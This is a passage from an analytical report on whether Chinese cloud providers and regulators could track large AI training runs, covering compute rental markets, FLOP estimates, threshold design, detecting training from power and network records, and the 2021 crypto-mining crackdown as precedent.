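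### Why revenue is a poor guide to chips

Most cloud revenue comes from ordinary computing. In the first half of 2025, AI accounted for a little over a third of the market for cloud computing power, according to IDC figures summarised by Tencent Cloud. A company that hosts shopping sites and corporate databases could therefore have a large market share but relatively few AI chips.

A provider also earns cloud revenue only when someone else uses its machines. In the third quarter of 2025, a shortage of advanced AI chips held back Tencent Cloud's growth, and Tencent divided the chips it had between customers and its own AI products, according to Omdia. Its 9% market share therefore partly reflected how it divided them. If Tencent had moved 1,000 chips from a customer to its own researchers, its share would have fallen even though it had just as many chips.

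Capital spending gives a better idea of how much companies are building. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent together spent 126 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, 105% more than a year earlier. That was 176% of their cloud revenue. Jefferies argues that cloud customers don't need to pay for all of it, because the companies can also recover the money through better-targeted advertising, better shopping recommendations and cheaper internal research.

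The second quarter was unusually high, and the average over four quarters was 111%. Capital spending also pays for buildings and ordinary servers, so nobody can convert it directly into a number of AI chips. The spending still shows that internal demand plays a large part in what these companies build, and a meter based on customers' bills would miss that demand.

Another omission is private clouds, which one organisation uses alone, often in its own building. IDC valued China's market for private and hybrid clouds at 145 billion yuan in 2025, and Huawei had the largest share. A bank that buys such a system from Huawei owns or controls the machines, so Huawei may know what it sold but have no record of how many card-hours the bank uses.

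### Smaller rental firms and local centres

Alibaba Cloud also said it had 38.1% of the wider AI cloud market, which includes model services as well as infrastructure, and that this was more than the next three companies' shares combined. The top four together therefore had less than 76.2%. At least 13.5 billion yuan of the 56.7 billion yuan market went to other firms, some of which would have been large clouds.

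The rest of the market is varied. According to IDC, suppliers of AI compute in early 2025 included data centre operators, cloud companies, hardware makers and newer entrants, which offered it through cloud services, equipment rental, sharing schemes and AI computing centres. Some suppliers build a cluster for one large customer, while others, such as Hongjing, also sublet.

Hongjing's deal with Company X shows that a smaller supplier can matter for large training runs. If each of the 128 servers holds eight cards, a common arrangement, Company X has 1,024 cards from that contract alone. If the cards are as fast as H800s and suitably networked, Company X could supply DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million card-hours of training in just under four months. A regulator that watched only the seven largest companies could miss a run of that size.

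Local AI computing centres raise a similar problem, although many may be unsuitable for the largest jobs. Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, explained in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* that customers are often in places short of electricity rather than where it is cheap. A half-empty centre with 300 cards may be able to adapt an existing model, but it can't host a run that needs 2,000 linked cards.

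The number of data centre licence holders is a poor guide to how many firms a regulator would need to watch, because a licensed firm may own no AI chips. MIIT could make a more useful list by including only licence holders with more than 1,000 linked cards in one place. Its facility surveys already collect some of the information needed.

Market pressure may shorten that list. CAICT reports that smaller cloud companies lack the technology and money to keep up, and that mergers and exits are accelerating. But the AI rental market is growing fast, which gives new suppliers room to enter even while older firms fail. IDC reports that the market's revenue more than doubled in 2025 and that demand is spreading from internet companies and model developers to manufacturers, hospitals and government bodies.

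Partners such as resellers were involved in 25% of cloud revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Omdia, which expects that share to rise. In some of these sales, the cloud company may not know who the final customer is.

### Companies that train on their own chips

Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent train models on their own machines and rent machines to others. Baidu also designs some of the chips. Its Kunlun P800 chip has been installed in several 10,000-card clusters since 2025, and these helped train a new version of Baidu's Ernie model, according to IDC. Baidu AI Cloud also offers training and inference to customers.

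Huawei and China Telecom are in a similar position. They trained the TeleChat models on Huawei's chips, and both run large public clouds. China Telecom's platform for coordinating compute had connected more than 77 EFLOPS by mid-2026, according to CAICT. That equals about 4% of the national total as of March, though the platform can also connect other companies' machines.

When one of these groups trains a model for itself, there may be no ordinary bill, and the own-use exemption may put the work outside the data centre licence. A regulator could still ask the company what it trained, but the company's legal duty to answer would have to cover its own work as well as its sales.

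DeepSeek probably owns the chips it trains on, although it isn't a major cloud company. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before DeepSeek was founded in 2023. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on newer H800s. DeepSeek calculated the model's widely quoted training cost of about $5.6 million by multiplying 2.788 million card-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, so the figure isn't evidence that it rented the chips.

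Companies outside the AI industry also tend to buy their own machines once they need enough of them. IDC and CAICT surveyed 250 companies and public bodies in 2026. CAICT found that organisations usually preferred to build their own systems when they needed more than 100 PFLOPS (about 100 H800s) and to rent when they needed a few dozen. Large state companies, leading banks and large internet companies were the main builders.

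DeepSeek-V3's cluster was about 20 times larger than that dividing line, so most developers of large models would own their chips if CAICT's rule of thumb applied to them. But the rule is based on ordinary business users. A bank can plan its needs years ahead and has the money to buy servers, while a young AI company may need thousands of cards within weeks and have little revenue to pay for them.

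Of the cloud users that IDC surveyed, 85.8% combined outside AI compute with their own data centres. They used rented machines for busy periods, short projects and temporary model adjustments, and kept sensitive or steady work in-house. Even an accurate bill from a cloud provider could therefore cover only a small part of such a customer's computing.

### Developers that rent

The best evidence that some large-scale training runs on rented chips comes from Zhipu and MiniMax, two independent developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu spent 1.6 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2025, including 1.15 billion yuan on computing services, according to Caixin Global (2026). Its spending on computing services was about six times its revenue of 191 million yuan for the same period.

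At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour, or about 14 yuan, Zhipu's fees would have paid for about 82 million card-hours. That is enough for almost 30 training runs of DeepSeek-V3's size, or for about 19,000 cards running continuously for six months. Zhipu would have used many of those hours for experiments and failed attempts, and the real price may have been different. The total also doesn't show who supplied the compute, so some of it could have come from smaller rental firms.

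MiniMax's main known cloud provider is Alibaba Cloud, which it paid $3.1 million in 2023, $10 million in 2024 and $58.3 million in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax attributed the increase to its growing need for training and inference compute. It had also compared several cloud companies and moved a larger share of its purchases to Alibaba, citing price, technical compatibility and stability.

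The rise continued after the listing. In August 2026, MiniMax raised its ceiling for Alibaba Cloud spending from 2026 to 2028 by 220% to $1.2 billion, according to TechNode's *MiniMax raises Alibaba Cloud spending ceiling to $1.2 billion* (2026). The original annual ceilings were $115 million, $125 million and $135 million. At $2 per card-hour, the new total would pay for about 23,000 cards running continuously for three years.

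MiniMax is not committed to spending up to the ceiling, and part of the money will pay for storage and for answering users' requests. Training was still a large part of MiniMax's cloud use. Its research and development costs rose by about a third to $253 million in 2025, mainly because of higher cloud fees for training, according to the Chinese news site Taibo.

Alibaba's records would help a regulator interested in MiniMax, but they might not cover all the compute it rents. MiniMax's purchases from Alibaba in the first nine months of 2025 came to less than a quarter of its research spending for the whole year. Salaries and other costs account for some of the gap, and payments to other cloud companies probably do too.

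MiniMax could also start buying machines. Hsiao (2026) reported in *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure* that the company was raising HK$16 billion, about $2 billion, in July 2026 to speed up spending on AI infrastructure and model development. Infrastructure spending can mean buying or renting, but MiniMax raised its Alibaba ceiling a month later, so it evidently planned to keep renting on a large scale.

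Other independent developers that train large language models, such as Moonshot and StepFun, could have quite different arrangements from these two companies. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, which makes Alibaba Cloud a natural supplier, but the investment alone doesn't show where Moonshot trains its models.

### How much falls into each group?

Nobody can calculate China's total training compute from these examples, because the developers that publish their spending are mostly publicly listed companies. National figures give a rough idea of the scale. China had 1,882 EFLOPS of AI compute in March 2026, and the IDC and CAICT survey suggests that about 40% of AI compute is used for training. That would be about 750 EFLOPS, or about as much as 370 clusters of the size that trained DeepSeek-V3.

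The 40% figure is an average across companies, so a factory with 50 cards counts as much as a technology group with 50,000. It also includes small jobs that adapt existing models. The number of clusters used for training runs as large as DeepSeek-V3's must be far lower than 370.

Estimates of the share of compute that companies rent vary widely. Xie Rendong, a manager at Tencent's cloud business for financial companies, put rental at 5% of total compute supply in November 2026 and expected it to reach 30% within three years, according to Yicai Global. Xie may have meant only specialist equipment rental, which the Chinese industry often treats as separate from cloud services.

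Estimating from revenue gives a higher figure. IDC put China's AI infrastructure rental market at an estimated 48.67 billion yuan in 2025, compared with Omdia's 39.2 billion. At 14 yuan per card-hour, IDC's total would pay for about 400,000 H800s running all year. Together they would provide about 400 EFLOPS, a quarter of the 1,590 EFLOPS that MIIT gives for 2025. The national total was only about half as large in the middle of the year, so the rented share at that point could have been closer to half.

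That calculation probably overstates the rented share, since customers also pay for storage, networks and support. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with 5% unless the two figures measure different things. Rented chips probably provide less than half of China's AI compute, though not necessarily a small share. If renters and owners use similar shares of their chips for training, rented chips would also do less than half of the training.

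| Where training runs | Known or likely examples | Evidence on size | Would customer bills reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented from a large licensed cloud | MiniMax at Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba had 38.6% of AI infrastructure rental in 2025, for training and inference together | Yes |
| Rented from a smaller licensed firm | Possibly some of Zhipu's compute | At least 24% of AI cloud revenue went to firms outside the top four, including some large ones | Yes, if the regulator includes these firms |
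| On the developer's own machines | Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent; probably DeepSeek | Probably the largest group, judging by rental estimates and capital spending | No |
| Rented outside the licence system | Unlicensed subletting or a borrowed licence | Market revenue and licence registers don't separate it from other rental, or miss it entirely | Only if the supplier keeps and surrenders its records |

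The last group is the hardest to measure because its members have reasons to stay out of official records. If an unlicensed firm rented servers from a licensed provider and sublet them to a developer, the provider's revenue would appear in the market figures, but its customer list would omit the developer. A firm that bought its own chips and rented them out privately might appear in neither. Smuggled chips and training abroad further limit any domestic count.

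Ownership of the machines used for the largest training runs may be more concentrated than these national figures suggest. A hospital or local government may own AI chips, but it is unlikely to link thousands of them to train a language model. The organisations that do so include the seven large companies, DeepSeek and a few well-funded independents. A regulator might therefore reach most large runs through perhaps a dozen companies, if it asked them about their own computing as well as their customers'.

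### Landlords that compete with their tenants

A dozen companies would be far easier to supervise than a whole industry. Inspectors could visit every major cluster, learn how each company counts card-hours and compare its reports over time. Large firms also have established billing systems and a lot to lose if they mislead the ministry that licenses them. China Mobile and China Telecom are state-owned, which gives Beijing another way to demand their cooperation.

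But the same companies would often be reporting on their competitors. Alibaba develops the Qwen models and rents chips to MiniMax, whose models compete with Qwen. Alibaba also held about 13.7% of MiniMax shortly before MiniMax's listing, and its businesses buy access to MiniMax's models. Alibaba therefore has reasons both to help MiniMax and to want to know what it is doing.

Alibaba already knows roughly how many AI chips MiniMax rents. A rule requiring Alibaba to find out what the chips are used for could give it much more sensitive information, such as when MiniMax starts training a new model and how large the run is. MiniMax might respond by spreading its work among more providers or buying its own machines, either of which would make its training harder to meter through one provider's bills.

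Competition for chips could make the conflict worse. Zhipu and MiniMax raised the prices of their model services because demand was strong and compute was scarce, according to Caixin Global (2026). If a cloud provider is also short of chips, as Tencent was in 2025, its own developers can't use the cards it rents to rivals. Such a provider could use a duty to flag suspicious customers as an excuse to delay or suspend a rival's order.

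A provider might also be too lenient, because it could lose a customer that may spend $1.2 billion over three years if it reported more than its competitors did. The temptation to underreport would be even greater when the provider was doing the training itself. It could describe a large run as maintenance or routine product work, or divide it among several internal departments in its report.

A regulator could check for this by comparing customer bills with the size of each facility. For example, if a cloud company had 50,000 cards in one building and billed customers for 30,000 of them, it would have to account for the other 20,000. Some would be idle or under repair, and its own teams would be using the rest. The company could still lie about what those teams were doing, but it would have a harder time hiding that they were using thousands of cards.

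The state's existing surveys and monitoring platforms could supply the facility figures for that comparison, which would work best for companies that own their buildings and report all their chips. A developer that kept its machines in several colocation centres with different landlords would be much harder to check.

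## Could a large training run be recognised from a provider's records?

Anyone who has a customer's bill for card-hours can estimate the most training that customer could have done:

FLOP = card-hours × 3,600 × peak speed of the chip × share of peak achieved

The 3,600 converts hours into seconds. The peak speed is the number of FLOP per second that the manufacturer says the chip can perform. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so a large training run often achieves 30% to 50% of the peak. Egan and Heim wanted to define their American threshold in total operations because providers could calculate the total this way from the chip-hours they already bill.

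If chips run at 40% of their peak speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 6.9 million card-hours on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is roughly that of the H800. A developer with 10,000 of these chips would finish in 29 days. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls, has a peak of 1.48 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the same run would need about 47 million card-hours.

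| Size of run | Card-hours on H800s | Time with 10,000 H800s | Card-hours on H20s | Time with 10,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.3 million | 10 days | 15 million | 65 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 29 days | 47 million | 196 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 289 days | 469 million | 5.4 years |

Card-hours are misleading unless the regulator also knows the type of chip. A limit of 10 million card-hours would let a customer with H800s do 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP of training, but would stop a customer with H20s at 2.1 × 10^24. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a job that ran for three months on 9,600 GPUs, or about 21 million card-hours. That would come to 3 × 10^25 FLOP on H800s but 4.4 × 10^24 on H20s.

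Itemised bills should make the conversion possible, because they have to show the specification of the service. The regulator would also need an agreed speed for every chip on the market, including Chinese ones, because the result depends on the speed assumed. Heim and colleagues calculated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% of peak. The formula gives about 38,000 chips for the same run if each has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, so they must have assumed a considerably lower speed. A chip's speed also depends on the number format. An H800 can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

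### Checking the formula on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, can be used to test the formula because DeepSeek published enough about the model to estimate its training compute without using the card-hours. Training takes about six FLOP for each parameter the model uses on each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, give the same two-to-one ratio. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

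At 40% of the chip's 16-bit peak, DeepSeek's 2.788 million H800 hours come to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a fifth too high. The two estimates match if DeepSeek achieved 33%. This error matters little when the thresholds under discussion differ by a factor of ten. An overestimate also suits a regulator that wants to know the most computing a customer could have done.

By the same calculation, Blue Kite, the hypothetical customer with 2,000 cards for 60 days, could have used at most about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP if its cards are as fast as H800s. A regulator interested only in runs above 10^25 FLOP could rule out Blue Kite without asking what it did with the cards, unless Blue Kite also had chips elsewhere.

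Much larger runs need a noticeable share of China's compute. To complete 10^26 FLOP in 30 days at 40% of peak, a developer would need about 96 EFLOPS of peak capacity. That is about 4% of the country's 2,592 EFLOPS, and would take about 96,000 H800s or 650,000 H20s. Over 90 days, the developer would need 32 EFLOPS, or just over 1%. Even the 90-day run would be among the largest orders any Chinese cloud company had ever received, so the provider would have little need for a formula to notice it.

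### Thresholds and why they age

The EU and the US have both set thresholds for training compute at round powers of ten. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks. The US order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government and describe their cybersecurity and risk management. Developers that met these duties could train models of any size.

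The US order also applied to hardware. According to Heim and colleagues, owners had to report any cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second (100 EFLOPS) and a fast internal network. Running at 40% of peak speed, such a cluster would complete 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A similar rule in China would cover technology groups that train on their own chips, whose training doesn't appear in customers' bills.

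DeepSeek-V3 used only a third of the EU's compute threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results close to those of the leading American models of the time. Better training methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a proposal for a worldwide system that could halt large training runs, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) expect this to make any fixed threshold outdated.

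Suppose new methods halve the compute needed for a given result each year. After three years, a developer could match the result of a 10^25 FLOP run with 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. Blue Kite could do that on 2,000 H800s in 18 days. A regulator could safely ignore Blue Kite at the start, but after three years it would be able to train the kind of model the threshold was meant to catch.

A fixed threshold can also become too low over time. As chips get faster and cheaper, more companies can afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, including companies far behind the leaders. The regulator then has more customers to check, many of whom are training models that are no longer exceptional.

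The usual remedy is to revise the threshold. The European Commission can change the EU's without a new act of parliament. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering a threshold whenever a new model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. They admit that the tests are imprecise and would leave a wide safety margin. A Chinese regulator could probably revise a threshold in a technical standard quickly, but providers would have to update their alerts each time.

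Revising the thresholds for training compute doesn't help with abilities that a model gains after training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for inference, points out that a model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts at a problem, sometimes at a cost comparable to a small training run. It concludes that the thresholds are still useful for deciding which models to examine, but can't be the only form of oversight.

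### Signs of training

The formula shows what a customer could have done with its chips. To find out whether the customer trained a model, the provider has to look at how the chips worked together and for how long.

The easiest clue is the number of cards linked by a fast network. A company that runs a chatbot can put copies of its model on many separate groups of servers, so a customer that pays for a fast network across 2,000 cards is more likely to be training a model. The type of card is a weaker clue. The H20's memory is fast relative to its computing speed, which suits inference better than training, but a developer that can't get other cards may still train on it.

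Over days and weeks, training usually puts a steadier load on chips than inference does. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems that AI creates, describes training runs as keeping thousands of chips at or near their rated power for several days to several months. Inference load rises and falls with users' daily and weekly routines. On a graph of hourly readings, a training run would look like a plateau and a popular chatbot like a series of waves. Xiamen's city platform calls for hourly readings of each customer's GPU use, which would be enough to draw that graph. But some inference is steady too, since a company that uses a model to process a huge archive of documents can keep its chips busy day and night.

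(The review puts the use of chips in training at close to 80%, which doesn't contradict the 40% in the formula. A chip can be busy most of the time and still perform far fewer calculations than its rated speed allows.)

Power use during training also rises and falls in a regular pattern, too quickly for hourly readings to capture. The chips all calculate at once, exchange their results, and begin again, often about once a second, and they use less power during the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on protecting the electricity supply from these swings, reports that the power use of large clusters may fall by 80% to 95% in a fraction of a second. Requests to a chatbot arrive at irregular times, so the power use of its servers normally lacks this pattern.

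Network traffic follows the same cycle. During training, the same chips exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals, and little traffic goes to the internet. Heim and colleagues found that providers often already have records of this traffic.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates numerical precision as an unreliable way to tell training from inference, because developers have trained large models with low-precision, 8-bit numbers. Repeated changes to a model's parameters in memory would be much stronger evidence of training, but the report estimates that a technique for detecting them could take up to three years to develop. In China, this monitoring might also conflict with the rule against collecting customer data without authorisation.

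### How accurate is recognition?

Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could probably recognise large training runs. They cited software that identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy, using records from over 3,000 jobs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They also warned that researchers had run most of the jobs in such tests themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate could be too high if providers had to report customers to a regulator. Newer tests are more accurate, but each leaves out something that matters in a commercial cloud.

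The most relevant study, *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), describes a system that Huawei Cloud has used since October 2024 on a platform where hundreds of internal users and partner organisations train models. Huawei wanted to find faults that slow training. It knew which machines each customer rented, but not how the customer divided them among jobs.

The system uses network switch records of which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. It puts any two chips that communicate into the same group. It then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, because traffic inside a server never reaches a switch. In a cluster of 2,880 chips, the system identified 19 separate training jobs from one minute of records, and Huawei confirmed the result with the customers. On a job with 1,024 chips, it also reconstructed the timing of the training steps to within 0.3%.

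The same method should show a regulator whether Blue Kite's 2,000 cards formed one group or ten groups of 200, without anyone opening its code or data. However, Huawei tested the system on a platform built for training, so the test didn't show that the system could distinguish training from chatbots and other work. The customers also had no reason to disguise what they were doing.

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether software could distinguish training from other work. They collected 1,404 recordings of 162 tasks, including training, inference, scientific calculations and cryptocurrency mining, on nine models of Nvidia chip. Once a second, they read nine measurements that the chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. The software correctly identified whether a chip was training in 98.2% of cases. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs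 when it had no earlier examples of that kind of disguise.

None of the machines tested had more than eight chips, so the test was far smaller than a commercial training run. Rahman and Tajdari found disguised training easier to detect on several chips than on one, which suggests that larger runs may be easier to detect. Detection software trained on data from one kind of data-centre chip usually worked well on another, but software trained on data from consumer chips often failed on data-centre ones. A Chinese provider would need new tests for Huawei's Ascend chips and other domestic designs.

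The measurements also pass through software on the server. A customer that rents a dedicated server controls that software and could send false readings. Evidence from the network switches or the electricity supply is harder to falsify because the provider owns that equipment.

Gargiulo's test used a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 to make 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Software separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. It recognised training mainly by the moment the chip updates the model's parameters, which never happens in inference. A probe on every chip would be impractical in a large data centre, and the result may not hold for other types of chip.

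A single meter for a whole building would be much cheaper. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter and looked for the rhythm of a training run in five-minute recordings. With at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also detected most disguised runs, and the most effective disguises made training considerably more expensive.

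A 1% false-alarm rate would still produce about three false alarms a day in a building with no large training run, so Kimpson and colleagues also combined the recordings over a full day to reduce errors. Other regular loads can also trigger the alarm. The study used simulated data, so the method has not yet been shown to work on a real data centre's electricity supply.

The simulated building also differs from a shared cloud. One large job used 90% of its AI computing power, whereas Blue Kite has only 2,000 of the 10,000 cards in its provider's building. The provider might need a separate meter for each row of servers to pick out Blue Kite's run. Even then, the rhythm would show that someone was training a model but would be poor evidence of the run's size.

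A regulator could reduce the number of errors by first using the arithmetic to rule out customers with too few chips for a large run. Rahman and Tajdari's software wrongly classified about 3% of the non-training recordings as training. At that rate, a provider that checked 10,000 customers who weren't training would wrongly flag about 300. If it checked only the 50 customers with enough chips, it would wrongly flag one or two, and an engineer could call them.

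Heim and colleagues proposed a similar procedure. The provider would list the clusters large enough for a major training run, verify who rented them, and ask each customer what it planned to do. Software would compare the answer with the cluster's behaviour, and staff would investigate unclear cases. China's providers already verify customers' identities but have no general duty to ask what they plan to do.

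### Jobs split among accounts and providers

These methods are much less useful if no single provider sees the whole job. A central register could help by listing, for every provider, each large customer's credit code, the type and number of cards it rented, its card-hours, and the rental dates. No Chinese agency has announced such a register, though Xiamen's platform is designed to collect most of this information for one city.

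Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^25 FLOP equally among five subsidiaries, each renting from a different provider. Each subsidiary uses about 1.4 million H800 hours, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If providers report only customers above 10^25 FLOP, none of the subsidiaries is reported. If the threshold is 10^24, all five appear in the register, and the developer would have to split the run among more than ten customers to keep each one below it. The lower threshold would also add many companies with no connection to large models to the register.

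The register would let the regulator add up a customer's compute use across its accounts and openly owned subsidiaries, but not across companies it holds through friendly shareholders, because cloud providers don't have to identify beneficial owners.

Dates and speeds matter as well as total compute. Parts of a run can happen at the same time, or a developer can begin a model at one provider and finish it at another. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how fast a customer can compute as well as how much it has used. A customer that rents 10,000 cards for one week uses relatively little compute, but a cluster that size could complete a very large run if the work continued elsewhere.

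Even a perfect register wouldn't show whether the five subsidiaries worked on the same model. Network records might, because parts of a run that take place at the same time have to exchange results. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, think providers could look for unusual amounts of traffic between groups of chips, but expect this to be difficult unless providers share information. Alibaba, Tencent and the other providers here are competitors, so a regulator would probably have to collect the records itself, though the register would at least identify the five companies to ask about.

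### Training across several sites

A developer may also spread a run over several data centres for ordinary business reasons. The largest training runs use well over 100 megawatts, according to Kryś and colleagues, and it can be hard to get that much electricity in one place. OpenAI and Google have already trained models across more than one data centre. With newer methods, the sites exchange far less data, in some cases 500 times less, so large runs depend less on the sites being close together than they did when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024.

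Monitoring by facility becomes less useful as training across several sites becomes more common. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 30 days needs 96 EFLOPS at a single site, but only 24 EFLOPS at each of four sites. Anyone looking at the sites separately would see four large clusters and no sign that they were part of the same run. A register organised by customer handles this quite well, because the same credit code would appear at all four sites.

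Power readings could confirm that several sites are running the same job. When sites work on a job in step, their electricity use rises and falls together, according to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), a paper on how grid operators could spot these swings. The evidence is weaker if the sites exchange results only occasionally, because their power use can then vary independently.

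Kryś and colleagues distinguish this kind of training, which one company coordinates, from "decentralised" training, in which many people or companies contribute chips over the internet and nobody is fully in charge. A register of cloud customers would miss contributors who own their chips, and those who rent would appear as small customers with no obvious link to each other.

For now, decentralised projects are small. By mid-2025, they had trained models with about 10 billion parameters, which scored lower on tests than conventionally trained models of similar size. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Kryś and colleagues expect the biggest companies to stay ahead, because decentralised methods reduce communication but not the amount of compute a model needs. A register would therefore miss small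 decentralised runs long before it missed the largest ones.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because it mixes training with inference. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a maths problem or fixing a program. Software scores the attempts and adjusts the model's parameters to make successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, though its purpose is training, and it can take up much of the compute.

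A training run can also be split across separate groups of machines. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of building a model, describes one set of GPUs for training, another for inference, and isolated test environments, spread over several clusters, where the model carried out tasks. The developer could expand each part separately. A cloud provider might therefore see a modest training cluster, a busy inference service with hardly any outside users, and many ordinary servers. If it counted only the training cluster, it would underestimate the compute used in the run.

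The formula is also less accurate here. A chip usually runs at a smaller share of its peak speed when producing text than in ordinary training, because it spends more of its time fetching parameters from memory. A late stage of MiniMax-M1's training, reinforcement learning on H800s, took about 258,000 card-hours. At 40% of peak speed, that would come to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, but the real figure was probably lower.

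A central register would record all these card-hours under the customer's name, whichever cluster they came from. That would be enough to cap a customer's total compute, but a cap on training would also need a rule on whether the model's practice attempts count as training. If they were excluded, a developer could do a growing part of its training outside the cap. To count them, the provider would have to separate them from answers to paying users, and the two can look the same from outside.

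*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of controls built into chips, warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge. The tests that reached 97% or 98% accuracy mostly compared clear examples of each, so they are weak evidence of how accurately the work of a customer doing both at once could be classified.

### Many small experiments

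Developers also use a lot of compute on experiments, failed attempts and small models. Wan and colleagues counted 778,135 language-model training jobs on ByteDance's platform in three months, or about 8,500 a day. Very few of these can have been large runs, because ByteDance doesn't have enough chips for thousands of them.

Together, these jobs can look like one very large run. The developer Zhipu's spending in the first half of 2025 would have paid for roughly 82 million card-hours. On H800s, that is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the old US threshold, although Zhipu may never have trained a single model close to that size. A central register would correctly show that Zhipu was one of the country's largest users, but a regulator that treated the total as a single run might wrongly accuse it of training a model above the threshold.

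Records of individual jobs would help, but one model's training can appear in them as many jobs. Wan and colleagues describe a model that ByteDance trained on 1,000 GPUs for ten days. Faults and deliberate changes interrupted the training so often that it was split into 28 separate runs. The training took up to 240,000 card-hours in total, but the average log entry would show fewer than 9,000, so a limit applied to each entry would have missed almost all of the work.

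A rule about single runs would therefore have to define when several jobs count as one. The natural test is whether each job continues from the model that the previous one saved. A provider can't normally check this because it can't open the customer's files. It could ask the customer to declare which jobs belong together and compare the answer with the number of cards, the timing and the network traffic. For example, if Blue Kite declared ten small projects, the provider could check whether the cards it rented had worked in ten separate groups.

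Some newer chips may eventually let customers prove such claims without revealing their code or data. These chips have a protected area that can certify facts about a job, such as which program ran. Heim and colleagues thought this could work for AI oversight, but in 2024 nobody had fully tested it in commercial use. Methods for certifying how much compute a training run used were even less developed.

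A central register of cloud customers and their bills would also omit experiments that a developer runs on its own chips. ByteDance's 778,135 jobs came from its internal model development, so the register might not include any of them.

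## Have Chinese regulators suppressed a kind of computing before?

China has never capped AI training, but in 2021 it banned cryptocurrency mining, another heavy use of computers. That campaign is the best available evidence of what Chinese regulators can do, because it also relied on data centre operators, network records and the communications administrations.

Bitcoin miners run machines that make vast numbers of guesses to find a value that meets a set condition. The first miner to find one adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and earns new bitcoins. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second, and one EH/s is 10^18 of them per second. Hashrate can't be converted into EFLOPS, because a guess is not an operation on decimal numbers. Most miners join a mining pool, an online service that combines their work and divides the rewards.

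### From Beijing to the provinces

On 21 May 2021 the State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee, chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He, called for action against Bitcoin mining and trading. *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (State Council of China, 2021) includes the call as half a sentence in a long list of financial priorities.

Provincial governments carried out the crackdown within weeks by closing mines. Sichuan, which has abundant hydropower, hosted 61.1% of China's Bitcoin mining at the height of the 2020 rainy season (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*). China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that provincial officials had identified 26 suspected mining projects. The officials reportedly gave power companies until 20 June to cut off every mine, and told local governments to carry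 out a "dragnet-style investigation" for others. In Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021), a former miner said working groups came to check that the machines had been switched off and removed.

According to the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Inner Mongolia closed 45 cryptocurrency mining projects in the first nine months of 2021, and officials expected the closures to save 6.58 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That averages about 17 megawatts per project, six or seven times the roughly 2.6 megawatts that the servers used to train DeepSeek-V3 would have drawn. Officials could find mines that large from their power bills and close them by cutting the supply.

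National rules followed in September, when the National Development and Reform Commission and ten other bodies issued a notice banning new mines and ordering existing ones to close. Some local governments had courted miners with cheap power and tax breaks. Beijing now made the ban on new projects part of its assessment of local governments' energy saving, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Mines still closing down had to pay an extra 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour, which Hainan raised to 0.80 yuan.

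The agencies also divided up the search. According to Science and Technology Daily, power departments looked for abnormal electricity use, telecom departments checked network traffic, banks watched for unusual payments and market regulators went through company registrations.

### Data centres and their customers

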